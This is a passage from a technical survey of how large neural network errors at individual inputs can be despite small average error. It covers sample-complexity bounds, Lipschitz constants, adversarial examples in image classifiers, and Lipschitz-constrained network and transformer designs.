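The number of samples needed can be an obstacle even without noise. Berner and colleagues ask how many samples any algorithm needs to guarantee a given $M$ for every target that is a ReLU network of a known architecture. The algorithm receives the target's exact value at each input and may choose each input after seeing the earlier values.

Suppose the networks have $\ell$ layers, a width of at most $3d$, and coefficients no larger than $b$. To guarantee $M\le1/1024$, the number of samples must be at least

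$$n \;\ge\; 2^d\,b^{d\ell}\,(3d)^{d(\ell-2)}.$$

For $d=15$, $b=2$ and $\ell=7$, this number of samples is about $10^{160}$, even though such a network has only about 11,000 parameters. Berner and colleagues observe that this exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. By contrast, the number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with $d$.

The proof uses a ReLU network that is zero everywhere except in one small cell of the cube, where it has a bump of height $H$. If the cube has room for $2n$ such cells, at least half of them contain none of the $n$ samples. When every answer is zero, the data are consistent with a bump of height $H$ or $-H$ in any unsampled cell, so any prediction at the bump's peak is wrong by at least $H$ for one of the two. Choosing inputs adaptively does not help, because the earlier answers are all zero and give no information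 about which unsampled cell contains the bump. Choosing them randomly doesn't help much either, since the samples still miss a randomly placed bump at least half the time.

The number of cells that fit depends on how steep the bump can be. If the steepest slope in the class is $\Lambda$, a bump of height $H$ needs a width of about $2H/\Lambda$, and about $(\Lambda/2H)^d$ bumps fit side by side. Depth enters the bound through $\Lambda$, which grows exponentially with depth because each layer of a network can multiply the slope. Berner and colleagues also prove that a number of samples of the form $(C/M)^d$ is enough, where $C$ is a bound on the steepness of the networks. Knowing that the target is a small network therefore helps little if its weights allow very steep slopes.

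Tighter limits on the weights make the bound much weaker. If the squared coefficients in each layer sum to at most 4, the lower bound for the same example with 15 inputs and seven layers is about $7\times10^{15}$ samples at $M=1/1024$. For $M$ above 0.011, it falls below one sample and gives no information.

This is also a worst-case result over targets. Every algorithm fails to learn at least one network in the class, but the network a developer wants to learn may have no hidden bumps. Berner and colleagues point out that knowing more about the target can remove the difficulty. For example, if a polynomial approximates the target well, polynomial regression can find that polynomial from a manageable number of samples, and a network can then represent it.

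In practice, the largest error can stay high even when the samples contain enough information to make it small. One network from the first section learned the function $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$ from 1,000 random inputs, and its largest error was 0.19. The largest gap between neighbouring samples is typically about 0.0075. If the sampled values were exact, joining them with straight lines would give an error of at most about 0.02 across such a gap. The network's largest error was about ten times that, so it probably came from the network or its training. Berner and colleagues report that conventional training often leaves large errors in some regions despite a good average, and they cite Adcock and Dexter (2021) for a systematic experimental study of this problem.

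### Smooth activations

Even when the target is very smooth, ReLU networks may not benefit from that smoothness at the worst input. Ding and colleagues prove this for networks fitted by least squares. Their conditions rule out the simplest explanations: the inputs are uniform on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, the noise is bounded, the target has Hölder order at least 2, and the fitted networks have bounded weights and a common Lipschitz constant. For networks above a certain size, which grows with the sample size $n$, the expected largest error for the worst target is at least a constant times $n^{-1/(d+1)}$.

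The average error can shrink at the optimal rate at the same time. In ten dimensions with a target of order 10, that rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and suitable ReLU networks reach it up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average error then takes 8 times as many samples, compared with 2,048 times as many to halve the largest error at the rate $n^{-1/11}$.

Suppose we add a cone of fixed slope and height $H$ to a good fit. About $nH^d$ samples lie under it. The cone adds about $nH^{d+2}$ to the sum of squared errors, but placing it where the noise happens to correlate with it removes up to about $\sqrt{nH^{d+2}\log n}$. Adding the cone there therefore lowers the training loss as long as $H$ is below roughly $(\log n/n)^{1/(d+2)}$, which is Stone's rate for a target that is only Lipschitz. This rough calculation suggests that if a network is flexible enough to form such cones, a smoother target may not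 improve its accuracy at its worst input.

Ding and colleagues also use an interpolation inequality to derive an upper rate of $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, assuming an average error of $n^{-1/2}$. In the ten-dimensional example, the average rate is only $n^{-1/3}$, so the inequality gives $n^{-1/18}$ instead of $n^{-1/12}$. The gap between the proven lower and upper rates is therefore wider than it first appears.

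For networks with smooth activations, they assume that the target is built from simpler functions, each of which takes only a few inputs. For each component, divide its smoothness order by its number of inputs, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest of these ratios. If the noise has light tails, the expected largest error of the smooth network falls at least as fast as

$$n^{-0.99\,\gamma/(2\gamma+2)},$$

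up to logarithms, and any number below 1 can replace 0.99. Similar bounds hold for quantile regression and for logistic regression, where the network predicts the log-odds of "yes".

If every component takes two inputs and has order 2, then $\gamma=1$, and halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples, regardless of the total number of inputs. If the target instead depends on ten inputs jointly and has order 2, then $\gamma=0.2$, and halving the error takes about 4,500 times as many. This is more than the lower limit of 2,048 times for ReLU networks, so the theorem does not show that smooth activations do better when the target lacks a simpler internal structure.

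The theorem also assumes that the network closest to the target obeys the derivative limits described earlier, with the same $A$ at every sample size. If such networks approach the target as they grow, the target must obey the same limits. It is then analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A target with only two derivatives appears to satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition but cannot obey these limits.

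For analytic targets with a fixed $A$, older methods already achieve a largest error near $n^{-1/2}$, up to powers of $\log n$. This follows from the earlier linear-space bound, because a polynomial whose degree grows like $\log n$ approximates the target closely. So this assumption about the target removes most of the difficulty before training starts. Ding and colleagues give no method for enforcing the derivative limits during training.

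Smooth networks did perform better in their simulations. The three architectures had the same depth and width, and each learned the eight-input function described earlier from samples with heavy-tailed noise. The table gives the results for one setting and, based on the fitted trend, how much each error fell when the number of samples doubled.

| Network | Average error at 2,048 samples | Largest error at 2,048 samples | Fall in average error per doubling | Fall in largest error per doubling |
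|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 1.51 | 35% | 15% |
| SiLU | 0.26 | 1.18 | 40% | 22% |
| SiLU with residual connections | 0.22 | 1.01 | 41% | 29% |

The largest error fell more slowly than the average error for all three networks. Smoothness only partly explains the differences between the networks, since adding residual connections, which make training easier, also lowered the largest error.

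These trends do not test the theorem. They come from only three sample sizes, between 512 and 2,048. The fitted average errors fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which no method can sustain on noisy data, so they describe an early stage of learning. The largest errors are maxima over 10,000 random inputs, which are sparse in an eight-dimensional cube and could miss a narrow peak.

Ding and colleagues also fitted networks to about 1.84 million US ozone measurements and predicted the effect of warmer weather. The SiLU network's map was smoother, with an average difference between neighbouring grid cells of 0.056 parts per billion, against 0.081 for ReLU. The true effect is unknown, so the smoother map may not be more accurate.

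### A separate network for each question

Banerjee and Sarkar train a separate small network for each queried input $x$ instead of fitting one network to the whole domain. Their method finds the $m$ training inputs nearest to $x$, trains the network on those samples alone, and uses its output at $x$. In the theory, training keeps the network's Lipschitz constant within a fixed limit.

The proof uses the neighbourhood argument behind the conversion. Let $T$ be the local network's mean squared error over the $m$ neighbours, measured against the true target, and let $R$ be the distance to the farthest of them. If the local error function has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

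$$|g(x)|^2 \;\le\; 2T + 2L^2R^2.$$

Training minimizes the error inside the small ball directly, so this bound, unlike the conversion, does not have to allow for all of the average error lying there. For a network of fixed size, $T$ is about $1/m$ up to logarithmic factors, however rare the ball is in the population.

The remaining choice is $m$. On a surface of intrinsic dimension $k$ with enough probability in every small ball, $R$ is about $(m/n)^{1/k}$. For a Lipschitz target, the two terms balance when $m$ is about $n^{2/(k+2)}$, and the error is then about $n^{-1/(k+2)}$. With a million samples in one dimension, $m$ is about 10,000 neighbours and the error is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Banerjee and Sarkar prove that no method has a faster rate at a fixed input for all Lipschitz targets. Their analysis covers smoothness only up to order 1, so it gives no faster rate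 for targets with more derivatives.

The right number of neighbours, $m$, depends on the target, which the developer does not know. A rule due to Lepski therefore sets $m$ by starting with a few neighbours and repeatedly doubling the number, stopping before the new prediction differs from an earlier one by more than noise could explain. This choice provably adapts to both the local smoothness and the intrinsic dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

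The constants in the proof are too large to use. For a network with 16 parameters and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the theoretical allowance for noise exceeds 1, the largest absolute value the theory allows for a target, until the neighbourhood contains about 85 million samples. Banerjee and Sarkar used at most 10,000 samples in the experiments and replaced the allowance with a much smaller one. They also trained the local networks without a weight penalty, which might have kept the slopes small.

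Local networks had mixed results. On the Doppler function with 1,000 samples, the median squared error was 0.023 for the single network and 0.003 for local networks with five neighbours. In a larger comparison on four test curves with 10,000 samples, a local network had the lowest median error on one curve, and older methods did best on the other three. Another test used 2,000 samples with inputs on a three-dimensional surface inside a 30-dimensional space, and on its Doppler version every local network did worse than every competing method. All of these figures average the squared error over many inputs, so they don't measure the worst error.

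The guarantee covers one input that the user fixes independently of the samples. This suits a patient with a single question better than it suits a login system, where an attacker can search for an input on which the predictor fails. Bounding the error at every input at once would need a further argument, because the method trains a new network for each question. There is therefore no single network whose slope limit could be used to extend a bound from one input to another.

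The method avoids the conversion, but the number of samples it needs still depends on dimension. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs $L^k/M^{k+2}$ samples to reach an error of $M$, where $k$ is the intrinsic dimension. Estimates of $k$ for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26, so with $L=1$ and $M=0.1$ the method would need about $10^{15}$ to $10^{28}$ samples, compared with the 50,000 training images in the data set.

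## What adversarial examples show about ordinary networks

An adversarial example is an input on which a predictor is badly wrong, even though it handles a very similar input correctly. In 2013 two research groups independently found such inputs close to ordinary images, for networks with good average accuracy. Adversarial examples are the best-known case of large errors at individual inputs despite a small average error, and they give direct evidence about the Lipschitz constants of trained networks.

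### From a wrong score to a wrong label

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

If the target's scores have margin $m$ at some input and the predictor ranks a wrong label first, the difference between the correct label's score and the wrong label's score has changed by at least $m$, so at least one of the two scores is off by $m/2$ or more. For a yes-or-no question with a true probability of 95%, the margin is 0.9 and a wrong label requires an error of at least 0.45. With a true probability of 55%, an error of 0.05 is enough. Counting wrong labels misses large score errors that leave the label unchanged, such as a prediction of 55% where the true probability is 95%.

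The predictor's own margin $\hat m$ limits how close an adversarial example can be. If each score has Lipschitz constant $\hat L$, two scores can approach each other by at most $2\hat L$ per unit of distance, so the label cannot change within a distance of

$$r = \frac{\hat m}{2\hat L}.$$

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that an input has no adversarial example within distance $r$ if its margin is at least 2 and the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$ around it. So a nearby adversarial example means that the margin was small or some score is steep.

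### What one adversarial pair proves

An input $x$ and an adversarial example $x'$ together give a lower bound on the predictor's Lipschitz constant:

$$\hat L \;\ge\; \frac{|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Yang and colleagues let an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness steps, as in the earlier example of a shifted image. A network trained in the ordinary way labelled 93.81% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.00% under attack. So practically every image it had labelled correctly had an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of about 1.72.

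Suppose the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 before the attack. Afterwards another label has a higher probability, so the correct label has at most 0.5. Its probability has changed by at least 0.4, so $\hat L$ is at least $0.4/1.72\approx0.23$.

If the altered image still shows the same object, the target has the same value at both inputs, so the whole change in the network's output appears in the error function $g$. Its constant $L$ is therefore at least 0.23 as well. By the earlier calculation for this cube, $L$ must be at most about 0.0028 to guarantee $M\le0.1$ from an average error of 0.01. The adversarial pair shows that $L$ is at least about 80 times that limit.

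Yang and colleagues also searched around each test image for the steepest change in the ten scores. They measured steepness as the total change in the scores divided by the largest change in any pixel, and it averaged 425.71 over the images. For some image, the total change is therefore at least 7.7 per unit of Euclidean distance, so at least one score changes by 0.77 or more per unit.

These numbers depend heavily on how we measure distance. If we use the largest change in any single value between the adversarial pair, instead of Euclidean distance, the same drop of 0.4 gives a constant of 13.

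### Upper bounds from layer norms

The conversion requires proof that $L$ is small, but an adversarial pair can only show that $L$ is large. The usual upper bound on $L$ is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer, this constant is the spectral norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU and many other activations never increase distances, so changing the input by a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $t$ times the product of all the spectral norms. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still derives this product as the basic upper bound for networks of linear and convolutional layers.

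The product is exact only when each layer's most-stretched direction reaches the next layer along the direction which that layer stretches most, so it can be far too large. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculate that if each layer stretches one direction much more than all the others, and these directions are random, each activation layer lowers the true constant by a factor of about $\pi$ relative to the product. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers between them, the product is about 100 times too large.

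They improved the bound by analysing neighbouring layers in pairs, which accounts for some of the misalignment. The table compares both upper bounds with the steepest slope they found by searching.

| Network | Product of layer norms | Improved upper bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |
| 4 layers, MNIST digits | 174 | 86 | 26 |
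| 10 layers, MNIST digits | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |

With two inputs, a fine grid covers the domain, so the last column is close to the true constant. For the ten-layer network, the product is more than 1,000 times too large. For MNIST, no grid is fine enough to cover the domain, and the true constant could be anywhere between the values in the last two columns. Scaman and Virmaux also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so an efficient method for all such networks is unlikely to exist.

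The gap is much wider for larger networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both bounds for ResNet50, an image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet images. The lower bound was the steepest slope among those images. The upper bound, the product of layer norms, was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, and it was already about $10^{27}$ before training. For a vision transformer, they could report only lower bounds. Its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their slopes can grow without limit when inputs are unbounded.

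Khromov and Singh argue that, near the data, the network's true steepest slope is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. In a two-dimensional example, the steepest slope at a training point was 136, and the steepest found in a search over a million points of the domain was only 144, while the layer product, which is the upper bound, was 389. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes for a smaller network, ResNet18, and measured slopes at a million mixtures of them. The distribution of slopes shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2.

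This is good evidence about typical slopes near photographs, but like the gradients that Finlay and colleagues measured, it does not rule out steeper slopes between the sampled points. The measured constant may therefore be too small, and the proven one is too large to be useful.

Ordinary training also makes networks steeper. The lower bound on steepness rose during training to 63 times its initial value in a network with 256 units per hidden layer, and to 40 times in one with 65,536 units. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the measured bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell, so larger networks are not always steeper.

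A language model can become less smooth while its average performance barely changes. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the loss of LLaMA-2-7B changes with the vectors that represent its input tokens. This slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens and much larger for a very small number. When they stored the model's weights with only 3 bits each, the slopes increased noticeably but accuracy fell only slightly.

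### A predictor rougher than its target

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that the cause of adversarial examples is still an open question. One possibility is that training produces a predictor whose outputs vary quickly from image to image, even though the correct answers vary slowly.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a smooth predictor could match the correct labels. For each data set, they found the shortest distance between two training images with different labels, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel value.

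| Data set | Usual attack size | Shortest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images are removed, images with different labels are at least three times as far apart as the usual limit on the size of an attack. An attacker who stays within that limit therefore cannot turn one image in these data sets into another with a different label.

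This separation is enough to construct a smooth and perfectly accurate classifier. Suppose there are two classes, $A$ and $B$, at a distance of at least $2r$ from each other, and let

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{2r},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(x,A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $A$. Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. It is at least 1 on $A$ and at most $-1$ on $B$. Its sign therefore gives the correct label for every image in either class, and no change smaller than $r$ can reverse it. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

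The construction requires every image that could ever occur in each class, but a developer has only samples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of samples, there is a family of learning problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. Separation between classes therefore does not guarantee that training can find the smooth classifier, although photographs may not resemble these constructed problems.

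Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. They compared ordinary training with methods that penalize steep scores or train on attacked images. The table gives four of their results for CIFAR-10, with the rate of change measured as before.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average steepest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
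| Penalty on gradients | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES (a penalty for changing the prediction near each image) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

The ordinary network is by far the steepest and by far the easiest to attack, but steepness alone does not determine accuracy under attack. Adversarial training gave slopes similar to the gradient penalty's but twice the accuracy under attack. The formula $r=\hat m/(2\hat L)$ suggests a reason, since a flatter score gives no extra protection if its margin shrinks by the same factor. The adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training images, 50 percentage points above its test result. It was therefore able to represent a robust classifier for those images, but much of the robustness did not carry over to new ones.

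These scores are from 2020, and a stronger attack could only have lowered them. Researchers had still not solved the problem in March 2026, when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) described it as long-standing and argued that solving it would require a fundamental change in what networks learn.

### When the target itself is steep

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In its example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small $\eta y$ towards the label.

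Each shifted feature is almost useless by itself, but with $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d\approx0.054$, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, reverses all the shifts, so the average then predicts the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

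In this example, a predictor can be vulnerable to the attack without being rougher than its target. The true log-odds of $y=+1$ given the input contain the term $2\eta\sum_i x_i$, where the sum runs over the shifted features. For a typical input with label $+1$, the attack changes this term from about 18 to about $-18$. The attacked input therefore looks like a typical example of the other class, even to someone who knows the data distribution exactly. A predictor that equals the target everywhere has $g=0$, and so zero pointwise error, but it still fails this robustness test.

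*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) makes a related objection to the Tsipras example, that it lets an attacker change an input's actual label. Yang and colleagues add that the example requires an attack as large as the distance between the class averages, while the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes. For the standard image collections, the separation measurements support the explanation that the predictor is rougher than necessary. But these collections are unusually clean, and a task with overlapping classes could resemble the Tsipras example more closely.

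### Failures away from the data surface

The bound $M(x')+L\delta$ from the section on the input distribution allows a predictor to be accurate at nearly every photograph but wrong at a short distance $\delta$ from the data surface. Adversarial examples may be errors of this kind.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on a data set whose surface they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a trained classifier and then found, for each adversarial image, the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image at nearly a right angle to the surface.

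A right angle between an adversarial change and the data surface is weak evidence by itself, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. If the surface has 26 dimensions and the input has 3,072, on average less than 1% of a random change's squared length lies along the surface. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) base their explanation on the fact that an attacker has many more directions that leave the surface than directions that stay on it. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also cites a theoretical result linking vulnerability to the difference between the input's dimension and the surface's.

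Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a more specific mechanism. They argue that the decision boundary, where two labels have equal scores, moves close to the whole data surface early in training. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, leaving every image a short distance from it. Shallow dimples are enough to label each image confidently because the scores change steeply perpendicular to the surface.

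They observed both stages in networks with two or three inputs. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. They also found that attacks restricted to directions off the surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones. Attacks along the surface needed much larger changes, which visibly altered the picture, for instance by painting a plane to look like a bird.

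The difference in attack sizes doesn't prove that the network is unusually steep off the surface. If a score's gradient points in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, its component along a 26-dimensional surface has only about 9% of the gradient's length. An attack along the surface would then have to be about 11 times as large as an unrestricted one, even with no dimples. The measured ratio would have to exceed 11 or so to support the dimple account over this simple count of directions.

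There is evidence that some failures lie on the surface. Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples there, such as an 8 with its tail removed, though these were harder to find. They regard such examples as ordinary generalization errors. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted approximately to the surface succeeded more often than attacks off it. This result and that of Shamir and colleagues both depend on an estimate of where the surface is, which may explain part of the disagreement. Defences based on returning inputs to the surface have a poor record, according to *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022).

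In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network's training images and gave each altered image the wrong label that the attack had produced. A new network trained only on these images, which all looked mislabelled to a person, still classified many normal test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes contain features that predict labels but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric alternative in which the attack shifts the whole data surface, and training on the shifted images produces a boundary close to the original one. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another with a different structure.

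A more recent version of the off-surface idea compares the sets of images that people and networks assign to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that the images a network confidently assigns to a class fill orders of magnitude more dimensions than the natural images of that class. The pattern appears in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a network classifies so many unnatural images as ships, some of them are likely to lie close to any photograph of a plane. The argument that these extra dimensions cause adversarial examples relies on a simplified model, so for real networks it is less certain than the measurement.

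### Errors near most inputs in high dimensions

A small set of errors may also be close to most inputs simply because there are many dimensions, without anything unusual happening in training. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, studies this with an artificial task in which the classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres an input lies on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1 and 1.3.

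The calculation is simplest for inputs whose $d$ coordinates are independent and standard Gaussian. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the predictor gets wrong, let $q$ be its probability, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

$$P(\text{input within distance } r \text{ of } E)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+r\right).$$

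It holds for every set $E$, with equality when $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Errors are therefore as far as possible from typical inputs when they fill a half-space.

Suppose the predictor is wrong on one input in a million. Since $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})\approx-4.75$, at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 standard deviations of an error. For $d=3{,}072$, that distance is about 9% of the typical length of an input, $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. At least 99% of inputs lie within 7.1 standard deviations of an error.

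Improving average accuracy increases the distance between inputs and errors very slowly. With an error probability of 1%, half the inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles that distance. A distance of 10 would require an error probability below $10^{-23}$.

These errors are close to typical inputs, but random changes rarely reach them. If $E$ is a half-space, moving a typical input 4.75 straight towards it reaches the boundary, while moving it 4.75 in a random direction typically changes its distance from the boundary by only about 0.09. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are connected in this way. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 3,072 pixel values, and the predictor errs on 1% of the noisy copies. The noise has a typical length of 5.5. If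 the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image, about 1/24 of that length. If the boundary is curved, the inequality still implies that at least half the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, but the original image may be farther from one.

The same effect occurs on the spheres, where a cap is the error set of a given size that lies farthest from typical points. In 3,072 dimensions, if errors cover one millionth of the inner sphere, at least half of that sphere lies within about 0.09 of an error. The other class is 0.3 away, so a typical point is much closer to an error than to the other class.

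However, the inequality does not force a classifier to make errors. A rule that compares an input's length with 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest number of samples, although standard networks are very hard to train to that level when the dimension is large. High dimension therefore explains why a classifier with a small error rate is vulnerable to small changes, but not why errors remain after training.

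Photographs also probably have too few dimensions for the argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the argument probably does not explain adversarial examples by itself, because real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a low-dimensional surface. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian on a flat surface with 26 dimensions, the highest estimate reported earlier for CIFAR-10. If errors have probability $10^{-6}$, half the inputs are still within 4.75 standard deviations of one, but a typical input is now only 5.1 standard deviations from the centre of the data. An attacker restricted to the surface would have to move an image almost that far. Textured images may be an exception, since some appear to have nearly as many dimensions as pixels.

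### Consequences for the conversion

Adversarial examples show that ordinary image classifiers do not have small Lipschitz constants. When the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, they show the same for the error function. A developer who wants a pointwise guarantee for such a network therefore cannot assume that training has made it smooth.

Adversarial examples are consistent with the conversion inequality, which guarantees a small error at every input only if $L$ is small. With $L=0.23$ and an average error of 0.01, the averaged bound for the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions allows an error of up to $0.01+0.23\times32\approx7.4$ at a corner. A probability cannot be wrong by more than 1, so this bound gives no information and no adversarial error can violate it.

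For the same reason, the conversion would not have revealed how steep these networks are. If the error is 0.5 at a corner and 0.01 on average, the conversion implies only that $L$ is at least $0.49/32\approx0.015$. The adversarial pair gives a lower bound about 15 times as large because it compares two inputs only 1.72 apart, while the conversion compares an input with the whole distribution.

A network without adversarial examples could still have large pointwise errors. The error function from the section on the cone, with $L=1/55$, reaches 0.56 at a corner of the cube while its average is about 0.00001. It changes by only 0.03 over a distance of 1.72, so an attack of the usual size would barely change the error anywhere. A test for sudden changes near ordinary images would therefore miss the large error at the corner.

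## Ways to make a predictor smooth, and what they cost

Ordinary training does not keep a network's slopes small, so a guarantee at every input requires an extra step. A developer can limit the slope through the network's design, average the output over nearby inputs, or check the error on a fine grid and use a known Lipschitz constant to bound it between grid points.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

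The product of layer norms is a poor estimate of an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant, but it is useful for designing a smooth network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, however deep it is. Dividing a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot increase this distance. Multiplying the network's output by $\eta$ then gives a predictor whose Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ is at most $\eta$.

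*Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (De Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such layers on a system that moves in three dimensions. The network had to learn the system's velocity at each position from 527 exact samples. The table gives results for 10,000 new positions. Weight decay, in the second row, shrinks all weights slightly at each training step.

| Network | Proven limit on $\hat L$ | Steepest slope found | Largest test error |
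|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | 76.1 | 2.95 |
| Ordinary, with strong weight decay | not given | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| Layers divided by their spectral norm | 8.0 | 5.1 | 0.29 |
| "Sandwich" layers, a more elaborate 1-Lipschitz design | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.34 |

The ordinary network fitted every training sample to within 0.001 but was wrong by 2.95 at one test position. Weight decay removed most of that error but does not guarantee that the slope is small everywhere. The two networks with 1-Lipschitz layers have that guarantee, and it did not reduce their accuracy here.

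### Transformers

Language models use transformers, which are harder to constrain because of their attention layers. Attention replaces each token's vector by a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products of token vectors. Suppose there are three tokens with the values $\delta$, $R$ and $-R$, and the weight of each is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first. The first token then becomes

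$$\frac{\delta e^{\delta^2}+R\,e^{\delta R}-R\,e^{-\delta R}}{e^{\delta^2}+e^{\delta R}+e^{-\delta R}}.$$

The slope of this expression in $\delta$ at $\delta=0$ is $(1+2R^2)/3$, which is 67 for $R=10$ and about 6,700 for $R=100$. The slope grows without bound as $R$ increases, so dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

If the token vectors stay in a bounded region, the slope is bounded too. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) use this in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* to argue that a transformer's representation of a text changes at a limited rate when its token vectors change. The limit can still be very large. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) halves the usual bound on the slope of softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, and derives a bound for a variant of attention that rescales its vectors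 to a fixed length. One term of that second bound grows with the square of the number of tokens, so for a text of 1,000 tokens it includes a factor of a million.

Transformers also add each block's output to its input. Even if each block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can double the distance between two inputs, so 24 blocks can increase it by a factor of about 17 million. Replacing the sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output prevents this.

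In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) combined this remedy with modified attention and a cap on the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They trained networks with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

| Cap on each matrix norm | Proven Lipschitz bound | Correct next tokens | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
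| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| none (ordinary baseline) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

With a cap of 16, a block of two matrices can stretch distances by a factor of more than 200, and the bounds for successive blocks multiply. The attention bounds also grow with the size of the vectors that earlier blocks may produce. The true constant is probably far below $10^{264}$, but nobody has proved a smaller bound for that network. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so it was operating far from the worst case.

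Even the bound of 10 is weak, because it allows a probability to move from almost 0 to almost 1. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root-mean-square change in a token's vector, and they cap the root-mean-square size of each input vector at 1. Two inputs can therefore be 2 apart, so the bound allows the scores for the next token to change by a root-mean-square of 20, which is enough to move a probability that far.

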